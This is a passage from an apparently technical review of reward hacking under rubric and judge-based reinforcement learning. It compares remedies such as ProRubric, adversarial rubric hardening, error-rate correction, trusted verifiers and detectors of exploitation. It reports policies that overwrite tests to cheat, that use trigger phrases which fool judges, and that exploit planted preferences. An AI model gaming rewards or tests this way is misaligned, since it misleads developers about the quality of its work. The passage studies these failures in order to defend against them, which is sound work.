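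The method could also drop a criterion that should always apply, such as a ban on false statements. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting such criteria but didn't test this.

### Requiring several criteria at once

Most rubric rewards add up the scores for each criterion, so an answer can make up for a serious omission by meeting easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes protocol-level rubrics, or *ProRubric*, to limit this. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For a medical emergency, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous causes, ordering further tests, and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care.

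Suppose a rubric has 12 equal criteria, and one requires the answer to send a feverish baby to hospital. An answer that meets only the other 11 scores 0.92 when the criteria are added up. If ProRubric puts the criteria into three groups of four, the answer loses the credit for the whole group containing the missed criterion and scores 0.67. The answer still gets credit for the other two groups, so ProRubric reduces how much meeting other criteria can make up for missing this one, but doesn't eliminate the problem.

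The researchers used a language model to grade answers on two measures. *Coverage* is the score on criteria written for each medical question. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria from doctors about whether the answer makes the right decision for the user.

| Training of the 4B policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
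| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric improved both scores over the usual reward, but appropriateness stayed well below the untrained model's. Shortening the answers by 42% barely changed appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar reversal on gaps in the rubric. ProRubric's results show that how the criteria are combined also matters.

Two simpler methods did about as well as ProRubric in some respects. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered about the same share of the lost appropriateness, nearly 40%. Training on example answers without reinforcement learning left appropriateness above the untrained model's and gave similar coverage, but it lowered the score on a medical exam by 5.7 points.

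The study also includes an inexpensive test that any developer could run before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. When the reward was the sum of the criteria, naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. With ProRubric, naming the item raised the reward by 2.2 points and deleting the advice lowered it by 2.2, so an answer that did both would score about the same as before.

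ProRubric also depends on a strict judge, because it turns each group into a criterion with several parts and the judge gives one verdict for the whole group. The most common specific mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found was accepting a criterion when the answer met only part of it.

### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model. An attacker model then tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If the judge gives it full marks and a second judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are preserved. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

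In one example, the question asks for the capital of France, and the answer names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the city, so the answer gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the continent.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. When the attacker only described possible weaknesses instead of writing full answers, accuracy fell to 71.7%. The researchers report that training with RubricArmor's rubrics produced the best policy in 13 of 15 comparisons.

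The attacks require many model calls per question but add no compute to training. They also cover only the exploits the attacker tries. DR Tulu's evolving rubrics instead respond to the policy's actual behaviour, but only after that behaviour has appeared.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a verifier's error rates, simple algebra can remove random errors on average. With a false-positive rate *a* and a false-negative rate *b*, the corrected reward is

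corrected reward = (verifier's reward − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

For the judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of +1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. The average reward is then 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. But individual rewards become noisier as the sum of the two error rates, *a* + *b*, approaches 1.

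Subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another would have no effect in GRPO, because it leaves the advantages unchanged. The published methods therefore apply their corrections after GRPO has standardised the rewards. One of them needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending a small model about 10% of the answers that a rule-based verifier rejects.

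Gupta and Joshi report that this correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule, though a related method gained up to 6.7 points with reward models. The correction failed when reference answers repeated the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against an exploitable false positive, and there is little reason to expect either to work. If the verifier accepts only one answer in a group, and accepts it because of a trick phrase, an average error rate can't show that this acceptance was wrong.

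Another approach directly reduces the advantage of suspicious rollouts. In a study of programming tasks where the policy could overwrite the tests, researchers found a pattern in the policy's activations that accompanied shortcuts. Penalising rollouts with this pattern cut the share that cheated from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of problems solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method requires access to the policy's activations and examples of the shortcut.

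### Using a trusted verifier some of the time

Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifiers with a perfect one. When they used the perfect verifier on every tenth step, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Training with the "python" trigger still collapsed unless they used the perfect verifier on every second step.

In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger even when training succeeded. Once every rollout contains the trigger, the policy stops learning from steps with the faulty verifier and learns only from those with the perfect one, which rewards correct answers with or without the trigger.

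A search agent has no perfect verifier, so a developer would have to use people or a stronger judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues say their stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge. At that ratio, replacing the training judge with the stronger one on every tenth step would make judging 2.9 times as expensive, and replacing it on every second step would make judging 10.5 times as expensive.

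### Detecting exploitation during training

A stronger judge costs less if it only monitors the run. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The size of the gap between the judges' scores is weak evidence of exploitation, because one judge may be more generous. But a constant difference in generosity can't make one score fall while the other rises, so scores moving in opposite directions are a useful warning. This warning could still mislead if the stronger judge's errors change as the policy changes.

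Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalisation gap*. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds each of these answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

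If the average is −0.62 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, the gap is −0.12. A gap near zero means the policy already answers much as it would if it could read the rubric.

Within each of the four Scale AI runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run often correlate, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. But 100 steps is a wide margin for the medical runs, which lasted about 450 steps.

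The gap also can't be used to detect a bad rubric, because it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, not how good the rubric is. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept moving towards zero until the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

The third option is to have a language model read the training logs. Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, which receives the step number, question, answer and score for each rollout, but not the separate scores that reveal the planted preference. It can inspect samples and run calculations, and it reports when exploitation seems to have begun and gives its evidence. According to Gupta and Joshi, it flagged all six runs in which the policy exploited a planted preference. They don't give its false alarm rate, which a developer would need to know before stopping an expensive run.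 Planted preferences such as self-praise also leave visible traces. In another study in the survey, a detector that compared ten rollouts by coding agents still missed most exploits that concerned the meaning of the code.

### Why a test before training isn't enough

An ordinary accuracy test can miss a dangerous error because the error is rare at first. Suppose a judge accepts any answer with a certain phrase, and the untrained policy uses that phrase once in 2,000 answers. A test on 500 answers has a 22% chance of including it. The training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* produced 512 answers at each of 300 steps, or 153,600 in total. At that rate, the phrase would appear about 77 times even if training never reinforced it.

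Average accuracy also doesn't show which outputs the verifier gets wrong, and training changes how often the policy produces them. Gupta and Joshi mention a model for scoring reasoning steps that withstood deliberate attacks in a test but was still exploited in training. They also mention a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies. Very inaccurate judges tend to make policies worse, but accuracy can't settle the choice between two fairly good judges.

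The survey therefore recommends that researchers report how the verifier behaves during training. These are the main recommendations for policies with a judge or a reference answer:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its version and settings, and separately those of the model that grades the final test |
| Error rates | False positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training |
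| Kind of error | Whether errors are random or systematic, and how the judge responds to deliberate attacks |
| Training | A trusted score beside the training reward, results for both the best and the final checkpoint, and variation between runs |
| Test | More than one model family, questions newer than the model, and comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone |
| Data | A check of the reference answers, and the verifier's published verdicts |

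The second row matters most for these problems because it would show whether false positives increase as the policy learns. The survey also advises against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign of healthy training. Yang, Guo and colleagues cite higher entropy as support for Rubric Dropout, but the scores from their stronger judge are better evidence.

### Remedies for agents with tools

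Most of these remedies come from experiments on models that answer without tools. The exceptions include Gaia2's added check on messages and the checks built into citation rewards such as CaRR's. Gupta and Joshi also describe a test of tool-using agents in which stricter graders and environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success, though the study didn't train any models. In a study of code-training tasks, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60, which suggests that fixing the task can be much cheaper than fixing the judge.

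The survey's ten families and reporting recommendations don't cover the summariser. Methods such as SumOne's can train better summarisers, but their developers measured the summaries and the agents' scores, not whether a policy learned to exploit the summariser's mistakes. Developers could adapt some of the remedies. For example, they could use a second model to check each statement in a summary against the page, much as the meta-verifier checks reported flaws, and measure how much the summariser omits and invents at the start and end of training.

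Improving the judge but not the summariser could waste much of the effort. In the earlier example where both models made errors, the reward gap between opening the right page and a wrong one was 0.4. A perfect judge would raise it only to 0.5, while halving both of the summariser's error rates and keeping the same judge would raise it to 0.6.
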